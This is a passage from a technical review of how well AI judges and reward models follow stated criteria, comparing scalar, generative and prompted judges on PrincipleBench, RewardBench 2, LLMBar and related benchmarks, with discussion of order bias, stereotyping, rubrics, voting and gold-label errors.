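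On a subset that people also judged, people recognised 94.4% of the responses that used the history too little, while the best AI judge recognised 63.9%. Across the whole benchmark, the judges mistook 26.6% of these responses for the opposite error, using information that should not apply. Marking the relevant turns in the conversation helped only slightly, so finding the information was not the main difficulty. Recognition rates can mislead without false alarm rates. A judge that called every response an overuse would recognise 67.7% of all errors, slightly more than Kimi K2.5's 66.5%, but it would also reject every correct response, while Kimi rejected 24.6% of them.

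A judge can also misuse a profile by stereotyping. Suppose a 78-year-old retired engineer asks how a heat pump works and says she wants technical detail. A judge that picks the simplest answer because of her age has replaced her stated preference with an assumption about older people. However, a judge given only a demographic profile can only generalise from the group, and tests based on such profiles reward it for doing so. If 60% of a group favour one answer, the judge is most accurate if it predicts that answer for everyone in the group, including the 40% who disagree.

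The evidence on how often judges stereotype is indirect. GPT-4 was confident and wrong about 95 OpinionQA respondents, although its instructions reserved high certainty for strong evidence in the profile. These errors are consistent with stereotyping, but some would occur even if GPT-4's generalisations about groups were accurate. Dong and colleagues raise stereotyping as an ethical concern but do not measure it. Liu and colleagues include responses that draw an unsupported conclusion about the user. Three of the four judges with published scores for this error recognised 86% to 91% of those responses. This is encouraging, but a judge may still draw unsupported conclusions itself even if it notices them in responses.

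A direct test would give the judge a user's stated preference and a demographic profile that suggests the opposite, then change only the profile. The verdict should stay the same whether the profile gives the user's age as 28 or 78, because she has said what she wants. PRISM could support a version of this test with real choices, because it records what participants wanted from an AI and their demographic details. The most informative participants would be those whose stated wishes differ from what most of their group prefer.

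## How scalar reward models, reasoning reward models and AI judges compare

A developer who wants answers scored by a written criterion can use a scalar reward model, a generative reward model or an AI judge. On PrincipleBench, the scalar models scored higher than the other two kinds, and even the scalar models that never saw the criterion did so. This is unexpected, because reasoning in text lets a model work out what the criterion requires.

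### The PrincipleBench ranking

Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from unpublished annotations of an earlier NVIDIA dataset that recorded whether people had found any of seven faults in each answer. They reworded each fault as a principle, so "contains repetitions" became "avoidance of repetition".

They also trained two models to apply principles. Each model reads a prompt, one answer and a principle, and decides whether the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is

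$$r = \ln P(\text{Yes}) - \ln P(\text{No})$$

If the model puts 90% on "Yes" and the rest on "No", the reward is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. The model can therefore rank two answers even when it classifies both as satisfying the principle. The scalar version, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, gives its verdict in less than 0.1 seconds per case. The generative version, based on Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning first and takes more than 10 seconds.

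| Model | Type | Receives the principle | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's principle model, 70B | Scalar | Yes | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | No | 89.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model, 70B | Scalar | No | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA's principle model, 32B | Generative | Yes | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | Generative | No | 82.1% |
| RM-R1 32B | Generative | No, writes its own criteria | 73.9% |
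| RewardAnything-8B | Generative | Yes | 73.5% |
| R3 14B | Generative | Yes | 67.2% |

The Bradley-Terry model is the best baseline for NVIDIA's scalar principle model, because Wang and colleagues trained it on the same prompts and answers. The corrected score of 0.2 calculated from these two models comes from a difference of only ten pairs, since the principle model got 446 of 487 right and the Bradley-Terry model got 436.

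A difference of ten pairs could easily be chance unless the two models mostly fail on the same pairs. They would have to share at least 36 of the principle model's 41 errors for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. The gap also depends on how the scores are averaged. If each of the seven aspects counts equally, the scores are 92.1% and 88.3%, and the corrected score rises to 0.32.

The ranking does not show that scalar models are better at following criteria, because two of the top three had no criterion to follow. The models also differ in size, base model and training data. NVIDIA trained its models on feedback from the same family of datasets as the benchmark, which gives them an advantage over RewardAnything and R3.

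A harder version of PrincipleBench could keep only the pairs in which people preferred the answer that breaks the principle. The underlying dataset records overall preferences, so NVIDIA may already have the labels needed to find these pairs. A model that isn't given the principle should score below 50% on them.

### Right in both orders

The scoring rule also favours scalar models, because generative models that compare two answers need the right verdict in both orders.

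When RewardAnything's choice on JudgeBench changes with the order of the answers, it usually favors the one shown first. Its accuracy is 77.1% with the correct answer first, 65.1% with it second, and 62.6% when requiring a correct choice in both orders. These figures imply that the model chose whichever answer came first on 14.5% of pairs, whichever came second on 2.5%, and the wrong answer both times on 20.4%.

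Wang and colleagues note that RewardAnything's strict score of 62.6% is below the 66.9% of the weakest scalar model in their table. But its average over the two orders is 71.1%, which would beat two of the four scalar models. The strict rule is reasonable for a developer who plans to show each pair once and needs a verdict that doesn't depend on the order, but it overstates the loss in accuracy for one who can run both orders and combine the results.

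The rule cannot explain RewardAnything's low rank on PrincipleBench. If A is a model's score under the strict rule, its average accuracy over both orders can be at most

$$A + \frac{1-A}{2} = \frac{1+A}{2}$$

because a pair that fails the strict test is right in one order at best. For RewardAnything this limit is about 87%, still below the scalar models that never see a principle. For Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM the limit is 91%, so that model might be about as accurate as they are.

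NVIDIA's own generative model judges each answer separately, so the rule does not affect it and cannot explain why it scores almost 8 points lower than the scalar version.

### Whether reasoning models attend too much to correctness

Wang and colleagues suggest that generative reward models' reasoning may focus on correctness and neglect qualities such as clarity, because they are built from reasoning models trained on maths, code and logic problems with correct answers. The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. NVIDIA's generative model scores higher than its scalar one on JudgeBench (81.4% to 76.3%) and RM-Bench (86.2% to 83.6%), which mostly test correctness, but lower on PrincipleBench.

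The scores for each aspect allow a closer test. If the hypothesis is right, generative models should do relatively well on accuracy and badly on the rest. (The numbers of pairs below follow from the published percentages.)

| Aspect | Pairs | NVIDIA scalar | NVIDIA generative | RewardAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94 | 89.4% | 84.0% | 61.7% |
| Clarity | 32 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
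| Relevance | 59 | 94.9% | 79.7% | 62.7% |
| No repetition | 39 | 100% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Right language | 24 | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Essential information | 89 | 92.1% | 82.0% | 80.9% |
| Prompt requirements met | 150 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

The results for NVIDIA's generative model partly support the idea that it fixates on correctness. It trails the scalar model by 15 points on relevance and 18 on repetition, but by only 5 on accuracy. It also does worst on science and maths prompts, where a fixation on correctness should do the most harm, getting 34 of 48 pairs right compared with the scalar model's 43. But it trails by about as little on clarity as on accuracy, and it got every language pair right, even though an answer's language has nothing to do with whether its facts are correct.

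The other generative models fit the hypothesis less well. RewardAnything scores lower on accuracy than on any other aspect. RM-R1, R3 and Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM also score slightly lower on accuracy than overall, and all three score higher on repetition. A model that gave too much weight to correctness should show the opposite pattern.

RewardAnything also suggests that reasoning helps a model apply many kinds of principles. When Yu and colleagues switched the reasoning off, accuracy on RABench fell by 14 points on maths prompts and by about 7 points each on chat and safety prompts. This test is limited too, because a model trained to reason may do badly without reasoning even if another model could do well without it.

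The gap between NVIDIA's two models may have simpler causes. The scalar model has more than twice as many parameters and a different base model. The generative model may also lose information in its final step. After writing a page of reasoning, a model tends to put nearly all the probability on its conclusion, so if it judges that both answers satisfy the principle, tiny differences in probability decide the winner. As described in the paper, the program also sets the reward to −50 if either "Yes" or "No" is missing from the 20 most likely next tokens. Taken literally, this rule could give the lowest reward to an answer that the model rated almost certain to satisfy the principle.

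The hypothesis could be tested on pairs where one answer is correct but repetitive and the other is wrong but not repetitive. If the principle concerns repetition, a reasoning model that gives too much weight to correctness is likely to pick the correct but repetitive answer. NVIDIA's data may already contain such pairs, since annotators marked both faults.

### Where the principle changes the scores

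RM-Bench is better for detecting an effect of the principle, because generic preference often picks the wrong response in its hard pairs. Wang and colleagues tested four scalar models that differ in how they use principles.

| Scalar model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no principle | 89.2% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained only on "helpfulness" | 85.3% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
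| Trained on many principles, always given "accuracy of information" | 85.3% | 79.6% | 70.9% |
| Trained on many principles, given one for each category | 85.5% | 80.5% | 76.3% |

The full model beats the Bradley-Terry model by 16 points on the hard pairs and loses by 4 on the easy ones, where the better-looking answer is right. This fits a model that relies less on generic preference. But the model trained on helpfulness alone shows about half of the gain, so that half comes from the training method rather than the choice of principle. With the helpfulness-only model as the baseline, the corrected score on the hard pairs is 0.30.

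The JudgeBench results suggest that a higher score alone does not show that a model followed the meaning of its principle. Choosing a principle for each category added 5.4 points over using "accuracy of information" throughout. But for knowledge questions the chosen principle was just "accuracy", and with that small change of wording the model's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.0%. For reasoning questions the paper lists the principle as "ethical compliance", and the model's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 74.5%. Ethics should not help anyone decide which solution to a reasoning problem is correct, so unless the listing is a mistake, the model scored higher with a principle that does not describe the task.

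### Two averages for one model

RewardAnything has two published overall scores on RM-Bench, 86.4% in Yu and colleagues' paper and 83.1% in NVIDIA's table, although both list the same results for each domain.

| Domain | Examples | RewardAnything | RM-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| Maths | 529 | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Code | 228 | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Safety | 441 | 90.2% | 95.4% |
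| Average of the four domains | | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Average over all examples | | 86.4% | 88.2% |

RM-Bench's overall score is meant to be the average of its four domain scores. Yu and colleagues averaged over examples instead, which gives more weight to maths and safety, the domains where RewardAnything does best. The maintainers of the RM-Bench leaderboard noticed the mismatch, and Wang and colleagues worked out the cause.

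The larger problem is that Yu and colleagues' table mixes the two averaging methods. It gives RM-R1's domain average, 83.9%, which makes RewardAnything look 2.5 points better. RM-R1 is ahead whenever the same average is used for both models. The claim that RewardAnything had the best overall score on RM-Bench is therefore wrong, although coming within two points of a model four times its size is still a good result. RewardAnything still leads on the hard pairs, with 81.5% against RM-R1's 76.7% in NVIDIA's table. Those pairs are also the most relevant to whether a model can put a stated priority above its bias towards detailed responses.

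### Exact constraints in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* scores scalar models and AI judges on the same scale by having both pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 and has 1,865 prompts in six categories. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. The exception to the four-answer format is the Ties category, where prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have many right answers. There, a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones.

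The precise instruction-following category comes closest to testing whether a model follows given criteria. Each of its 160 prompts is a real question with an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u or ending every sentence with an emoji. A program checks which of the four answers to each prompt comply, and only one does.

All four answers to a prompt come from the same model, as in IF-RewardBench, to keep differences in writing ability small. The researchers also removed constraints that usually make an answer worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. These choices should keep the criterion-blind baseline near 25%. They also remove a bias that the researchers found in separate tests, where reward models slightly favoured answers written by the model they were built from.

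The focus category has 495 prompts and extends the idea behind LLMBar. For each prompt, one answer addresses the user's question and three address slightly different ones. For example, when the question is about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion.

| Model | Type | Precise instructions | Focus | Average of six categories |
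|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 66.3% | 98.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 61.9% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 54.4% | 92.1% | 75.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 50.0% | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 4B | Scalar | 46.3% | 96.6% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar | 45.6% | 96.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 41.9% | 86.2% | 76.5% |
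| QRM-Gemma-2 27B | Scalar | 37.2% | 95.4% | 76.7% |

The small Skywork models almost always catch off-topic answers but fail on more than half of the precise-instruction items, which test exact constraints. After correction for the 25% chance level, the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 0.95 on focus and 0.28 on precise instructions. Even the leading model scores only 0.55 on precise instructions.

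The benchmark doesn't show whether a model failed to detect a broken constraint or detected it but gave it too little weight. Detection is probably a large part of the problem, since a scalar model has to check every word for a missing letter without writing out any intermediate steps.

Reasoning in text should make such checks easier, and some results suggest that it does. Among the 21 leading models in the paper's main table, the median score on precise instructions is 54.4% for the six models classed as AI judges and 42.8% for the other 15. On focus, the AI judges have the lower median, 89.2% compared with 95.4%. The AI judges also had an advantage, because the researchers tried two prompts for each one and reported the better result. But scores differ more within each type than between the types. The highest score on precise instructions belongs to a scalar model, and a model of the same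 size from the same maker, built on a different base, scores 16 points lower.

The researchers' own training runs suggest a reason for the gap between focus and precise instructions. Ordinary preference data seem to teach a reward model to recognise an answer to the wrong question, but not to check an exact constraint. Reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter base on two different collections of preferences scored 71.3% and 93.7% on focus, but 35.6% and 37.5% on precise instructions. Using a larger model did not improve scores on precise instructions either. With the same combined data, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 scored 44.4% at 8 billion parameters and 41.9% at 70 billion, a difference well within the margin of error for 160 prompts.

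Skywork's 84.1% is the highest score in the paper's table. The paper's introduction puts the leading models below 40% on precise instructions, but that figure is out of date. Comparable scores for the frontier models of 2026 are scarce, partly because later papers often use only some of the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics*, for example, drops the Ties category and sets aside another 500 cases to develop its method, which leaves 1,263 for testing, so its averages cannot be compared with the 84.1%.

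### The same base model in two roles

An 8-billion-parameter reward model and Gemini differ in more than type, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of type. A fairer comparison would use a reward model and a judge built from the same base model, and two sets of results on RewardBench 2 come close to this. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026, a team unrelated to NVIDIA's) tested 13 small general models as AI judges. Skywork's reward models start from some of the same model families and sizes. The judge columns below show the best result from three prompting methods.

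| Base model | Focus, as a judge | Focus, as a Skywork reward model | Precise instructions, as a judge | Precise instructions, as a Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 51.3% | 96.6% | 13.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.3% | 96.4% | 17.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 3B | 21.0% | 96.0% | 20.2% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 98.4% | 23.5% | 66.3% |

At this size, training as a reward model makes a large difference, though the judges' scores probably exaggerate it. All four judges score below chance on precise instructions, and Qwen3 4B scored only 4.9% with one prompt, which is hard to explain by poor judgment alone. The researchers limited outputs to 512 tokens, so some judges may have been cut off before reaching a verdict. Some may also have given several answers the same rating. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 8B, given a clear principle, scored 74.4% on the hard part of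 RM-Bench, well above the scalar models in their table.

The same study also used small models in a different way. The model reads an answer and predicts the instruction behind it, and the answer's reward depends on how many words the prediction shares with the real instruction. This raised average accuracy on focus to 59.6%, more than twice the result of any judging prompt. Accuracy on precise instructions reached only 23.3%, because these are harder to infer from an answer. For example, a reader can usually tell that an essay is about the environmental effects of the atomic bomb but will rarely notice that it never uses the letter u.

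None of these comparisons tests a criterion that opposes a strong preference. Pitis and colleagues did, by asking for high ratings for bad answers, and the two large general models came closer to fully reversing their ratings than the scalar models did. So large general models seem the safer choice for an unusual criterion, while a trained scalar model is faster and often more accurate when the criterion describes something most people want.

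## What prompting does for adherence to stated criteria

A developer who uses a general model as a judge can change its verdicts without training it, by adding instructions to the prompt or by asking the model to write something before it gives a verdict. LLMBar was an early test of these methods and includes pairs of answers in which the more polished one breaks the instruction.

### What each strategy adds

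Take the earlier instruction "Name one houseplant that is safe for cats", with "Spider plant" as one answer and a fluent paragraph about harmful plants as the other. With the plain prompt, the judge reads all three texts and picks an answer. Zeng and colleagues compared this with five main additions:

- Explicit rules: the prompt lists general rules, such as to "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction".
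- Metrics: the judge first lists what a good answer to this instruction needs, for example that it names exactly one plant and that the plant is harmless to cats. It then compares the answers with that list in its prompt.
- A reference answer: the judge first answers the instruction itself, perhaps with "Boston fern", and then compares the two answers with its own in view.
- Reasoning: the judge writes a short argument before its choice.
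- Swapping: the judge reasons about the pair in both orders. If its two verdicts conflict, it reads both arguments and makes a final choice.

Another method tested was ChatEval, in which several copies of a model play different roles and discuss the pair before voting. The table shows GPT-4's results from 2023. The last column is derived from the average accuracy and how often the verdicts agreed across the two orders.

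| GPT-4's prompt | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 73.1% | 68% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 76% |
| Rules and reasoning | 94.5% | 76.6% | 70% |
| Rules and discussion | 91.5% | 78.9% | 70% |
| Rules and swapping | 94.5% | 80.1% | 78% |
| Rules and swapping, with reasoning in the final choice | 94.0% | 80.3% | 79% |
| Rules and metrics | 93.0% | 82.0% | 76% |
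| Rules and reference answer | 95.5% | 82.6% | 77% |
| Rules, metrics and reference answer | 96.0% | 82.8% | 77% |

The rules, which set the judge's priorities and take almost no effort to add, account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points between the plain prompt and the best one. Metrics and a reference answer seem to help by making it easier to see which answer meets the instruction, as they did with the sums in base 9. Their benefit is clearest on the Neighbor pairs, where the wrong answer addresses a different question. GPT-4's accuracy there rose from 78.7% with rules to 85.4% with all three additions. On the 47 GPTOut pairs it fell from 77.7% to 72.3%, a difference of only two or three pairs.

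Swapping the order of the two responses barely changed average accuracy, but it produced the most verdicts that were correct in both orders. It is therefore the best of these methods for a developer who needs verdicts that do not depend on order, though it requires two or three calls per pair.

### Whether reasoning argues for the polished answer

Reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on all four parts of the Adversarial set. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written arguments often leaned more strongly towards the answer with better surface quality. For example, a paragraph about toxic plants gives a judge more to praise than the answer "Spider plant", and after writing that praise, the judge is likely to give a verdict that agrees with it.

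The figures support this only in part. GPT-4 chose the wrong answer in both orders on 14.7% of the Adversarial pairs with rules alone and on 17.2% with reasoning, which is consistent with a stronger preference for polished answers. But the share of pairs on which its choice changed with the order also rose, from 9.0% to 12.4%, and this accounts for about two fifths of the lost accuracy. The total loss is about 12 of 319 pairs, so this is modest evidence about one model.

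Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a 2025 or 2026 reasoning model on LLMBar with its reasoning switched on and off, which would test whether the finding holds for these models. The indirect evidence mostly goes against the finding. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a large study of judging methods by a different team from PersEvalBench's, gave 38 models a prompt that included rules and asked for only a verdict. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored highest on LLMBar's Adversarial set, with 88.6% compared with 84.5% for the best version of GPT-4o. On the Natural set it scored five points below GPT-4o. If reasoning had made o1-mini favour polish, it should have done worse on the Adversarial set. However, the two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the difference in their scores.

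*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested newer judges on all 419 LLMBar pairs. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0%, compared with about 87% for GPT-4 with rules, metrics and a reference answer. People agree with one another on 94% of the pairs. Surface features and answer order still affect some newer models. MiniMax-M2.7 changed its verdict on 14.7% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the MiniMax models had a verbosity bias of roughly 13% on answers padded with harmless filler.

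More reasoning does not always change the result. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. Switching between low and medium reasoning effort changed accuracy by 0.1 points on average. The judges had the correct answers in front of them, so they were unlikely to be misled by polished writing. In TradeoffBench, by contrast, judges have to apply a rule for combining criteria, and models with reasoning switched on hardly ever broke it. The 2023 warning is therefore best read as advice about asking an older chat model for a short argument, and is not a good reason to switch off a current model's reasoning.

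### What a full rubric adds

LLMBar's rules state one priority for every pair. Murugadoss and colleagues tested whether more detailed instructions help, with 34 criteria such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness. As well as the three prompts described earlier (a generic request, the criterion's name and a full rubric), they used a score that involves no prompt at all. Perplexity measures how predictable a model finds a text. For a text x of N tokens that answers task Q, it is

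$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid Q, x_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity is usually low for fluent, conventional text and high for text full of mistakes. The table shows how well each score correlated with human ratings.

| Judge | Generic request | Name of criterion | Full rubric | Perplexity |
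|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | not available |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| Prometheus-2 | not reported | not reported | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Across the six models that received all three prompts, naming the criterion raised the average correlation from 0.304 to 0.341, and giving the full rubric raised it only a little further, to 0.358. The rubric helped the two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, but made Phi-3 worse.

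Gains were larger than average on unusual tasks. On one set of stories with criteria such as how well the plot obeys common sense, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic request to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the rubric. On conversations rated for qualities such as naturalness, it rose from 0.421 to 0.426 with the name and stayed there with the rubric. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same contrast with newer models. Detailed prompts did not improve agreement with people on how positive a sentence is, but improved it on how toxic a sentence is, which people agree on less.

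Perplexity is a useful baseline because it is computed without reference to the criterion. On the criteria that Murugadoss and colleagues group under content, such as fluency, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. On readability the gap was much wider, at 0.731 to 0.341 with the full rubric. High agreement with human ratings on such criteria is therefore weak evidence that a judge follows them. Prometheus-2 did particularly poorly, because its developers trained it to apply rubrics, yet its scores with a rubric agreed with human ratings less than its own perplexity did.

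The correlation of exactly 1.000 between perplexity and human ratings of harmlessness deserves less weight than the other figures. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that safety training explains it, but a very small number of rated examples seems more likely, since real ratings rarely produce a perfect correlation.

### Ignoring a rubric or already agreeing with it

GPT-4 Turbo's small gain could mean that it ignored the rubric or that it already judged by much the same standard. Telling these apart requires changing what the rubric rewards, because under either explanation the scores would barely move when the original rubric is added.

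Murugadoss and colleagues' example rubric for stories gives 1 to a story full of absurd things and 5 to one that fits common sense. A researcher could write a rubric for absurdist fiction that gives 5 to the most absurd story and apply it to the same stories. The researcher wouldn't need new human ratings, since a story that people rated h for common sense should now get 6 − h. Suppose a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the original ratings. If the judge ignores the new rubric, the correlation with those ratings stays at 0.47. If it follows the new rubric as closely as its scores matched the old one, the correlation falls to about −0.47. A value near zero would suggest that both standards affect the scores and offset each other. The new rubric should describe absurdity directly rather than only renumber the old scale, because judges also have default interpretations of high numbers.

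When Pitis and colleagues asked for high ratings for bad answers, GPT-4 Turbo went most of the way to fully reversing its ratings, so it does not ignore unusual criteria. Its small gain from ordinary rubrics is therefore more likely because its judgments already agreed with them than because it ignored them, although a five-level rubric is easier to overlook than a blunt request to reverse the scale. Both explanations remain open for Mistral and the other small models.

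### Criteria written for one task

A judge is less likely to have already learned a standard that was written for a single prompt. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used BiGGen Bench, whose hand-written criteria differ from prompt to prompt, and removed parts of the judge's input one at a time. The figures are correlations between human scores and the average of five scores from the judge.

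| What the judge received | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Llama 3.1 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria hurt both models' performance more than removing the reference answer did. The criteria and the reference answer also partly substitute for each other. Without the criteria, GPT-4o's performance fell by 0.075 if it still had a reference answer and by 0.151 if it did not. A good reference answer meets the criteria, so a judge can infer some of them from it.

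Reasoning added 0.002 when GPT-4o had both and 0.065 when it had neither. This makes sense if reasoning mainly helps a judge work out what a good answer needs, because there is less to work out once the prompt contains that information. Yamauchi and colleagues tested only these two models, neither of which had the extended reasoning of later systems.

Describing only the lowest and highest scores on the scale gave the best agreement with people, so descriptions of scores 2, 3 and 4 may not be worth writing. Averaging five scores raised GPT-4o's correlation to 0.666, from 0.635 when using its single most likely output. Unlike a majority vote, an average can fall between 4 and 5 when the judge gives some of each.

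Human scores for these answers partly reflect their general quality. The experiment shows that the criteria contained information the judge needed, but it doesn't show that the judge would follow them when they conflict with its own strong preference.

### Strict prompts, batches and repeated votes

RuVerBench has human labels for single rubric items, so individual decisions can be examined more closely. Peng and colleagues tried several judging methods with six models on a fifth of the benchmark, including a flexible prompt to accept equivalent wording, a strict prompt to accept only explicit and complete fulfilment, and a majority vote over five verdicts. The figures below are changes in balanced accuracy on the coding sessions, in points. The first two columns compare each prompt with the default, and the last compares the majority vote with a single verdict.

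| Judge | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −5.6 | +8.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | +2.0 |

The table lists the judges by their coding scores on the full benchmark, best first. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest gained the most, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points with the strict prompt, and Seed 2.0 Pro's score hardly changed. The sample is also small. It contains a fifth of the coding items, about 169, and probably only three of the unmet ones concern planning. One changed verdict among those three would shift a judge's overall score by about four points, so many of the differences in the table could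 come from one or two verdicts.

A simpler explanation is that these prompts change how readily a judge accepts an answer. A strict prompt would then help a judge that accepts too many answers and harm one that already rejects too many. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results fit this explanation. Their longest prompt left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, but wrongly accepted answers fell from about 17 to 11 (81% to 52% of errors), while wrongly rejected ones rose from about 4 to 10. The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated because the labels for most items came from near-unanimous agreement among the same judges. Developers should check whether a judge accepts or rejects too many answers before telling it to be strict.

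Checking several items in one call saves money because the judge reads the long output only once. The effect on accuracy was mixed and mostly small for research reports, but every model lost accuracy on coding sessions with four or five items per call. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4, which would leave GLM-5.1 no better than chance. Divided attention probably explains part of this, and RubricEval also found that separate calls work better. But a longer list of verdicts also gives more chances for a formatting error, and Peng and colleagues' program assigned a random verdict whenever it could not parse the judge's output, which alone would push scores towards 50%.

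Majority voting helps with some errors and makes others permanent. If a judge gets an item right with probability p on each call, a majority of three independent calls is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If a judge has a 90% chance of being right on an item, the majority of three independent votes is right 97% of the time, but if its chance is 10%, the majority is right only 3% of the time. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the gain from voting came from the first three to five votes, and gpt-oss-120b lost 3.6 points with nine. That model was right in fewer than half of nine runs on about a fifth of the coding items, and voting makes a correct verdict less likely on such items.

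Yang and colleagues measured the same limit on LLMBar. The smallest Qwen3 judge scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Its errors correlated above 0.94 across votes, so it made nearly the same mistakes each time. Different models make more varied mistakes, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Discussion between models is less promising. When Yang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge debate with GLM-5.1, the pair scored 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored alone.

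### Choosing a method for a given judge

How much prompting helps depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested 15 judging methods with 25 open models. Seven methods were significantly better on average than the prompt with simple rules, and weaker models tended to gain more. PRePair, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them, was the best on average, but it ranked only seventh by the best score each method reached with any model. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence about which method will suit another. The ranking of the models changed much less from one method to the next, so choosing a better model is a more reliable way to improve results than choosing a better method.

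Elaborate prompts can also make a judge revert to generic preference. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the prompts from three popular chatbot benchmarks. On LLMBar's Adversarial set, its accuracy fell from 84.5% with the simple rules to between 70.2% and 78.8%. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, its accuracy rose from 79.8% to between 83.2% and 84.0%. The MT-Bench gain is only seven or eight pairs, but a developer who tuned a prompt on that set alone would have chosen one that was worse for judging instruction-following.

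With a strong recent model, a developer can rely on a few simple measures. The prompt should state which criterion takes priority and give criteria written for the task. Long outputs need a separate call for each item, and pairs need to be judged in both orders. Once the criteria are clear, asking for extra reasoning is unlikely to help much.

Putting the rules in the prompt is not enough for a small model. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 50.9% on the Adversarial set even with them. OffsetBias, a judge trained from the similar Llama 3 8B, scored 79.9%, compared with 43.6% for the original model. But training does not always help. Prometheus-2 scored 37.3%, while the model it was trained from scored 58.9%.

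Developers can test each criterion separately, whichever model they use as the judge. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, do this when they write rubrics for training. They grade an answer by hand and check that the judge agrees, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips and check that the judge's verdict flips too. In one case, the criterion was that a poem should avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The experts rewrote the criterion to define poetic alliteration as repeated initial consonants in stressed syllables, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the answer. They also include the correct answer in any criterion about facts, so that the judge does not have to recall it. The paper supports the procedure with examples rather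 than accuracy figures, but the procedure needs only two answers per criterion and directly tests whether the judge's verdict depends on that criterion.

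## Whether the gold labels are right

The experts at Surge AI test a judge against verdicts they reached by hand, so any mistakes in those verdicts make the test less accurate. Benchmarks have the same weakness, because a judge that follows its criterion perfectly loses points wherever the gold label is wrong. A judge can also gain points while ignoring the criterion if the label can be guessed without it.

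### Three kinds of fault

A gold label can be wrong. In LLMBar's pair about a cube with side 4, the supposedly correct answer gave the surface area as 144 until the researchers corrected it to 96.

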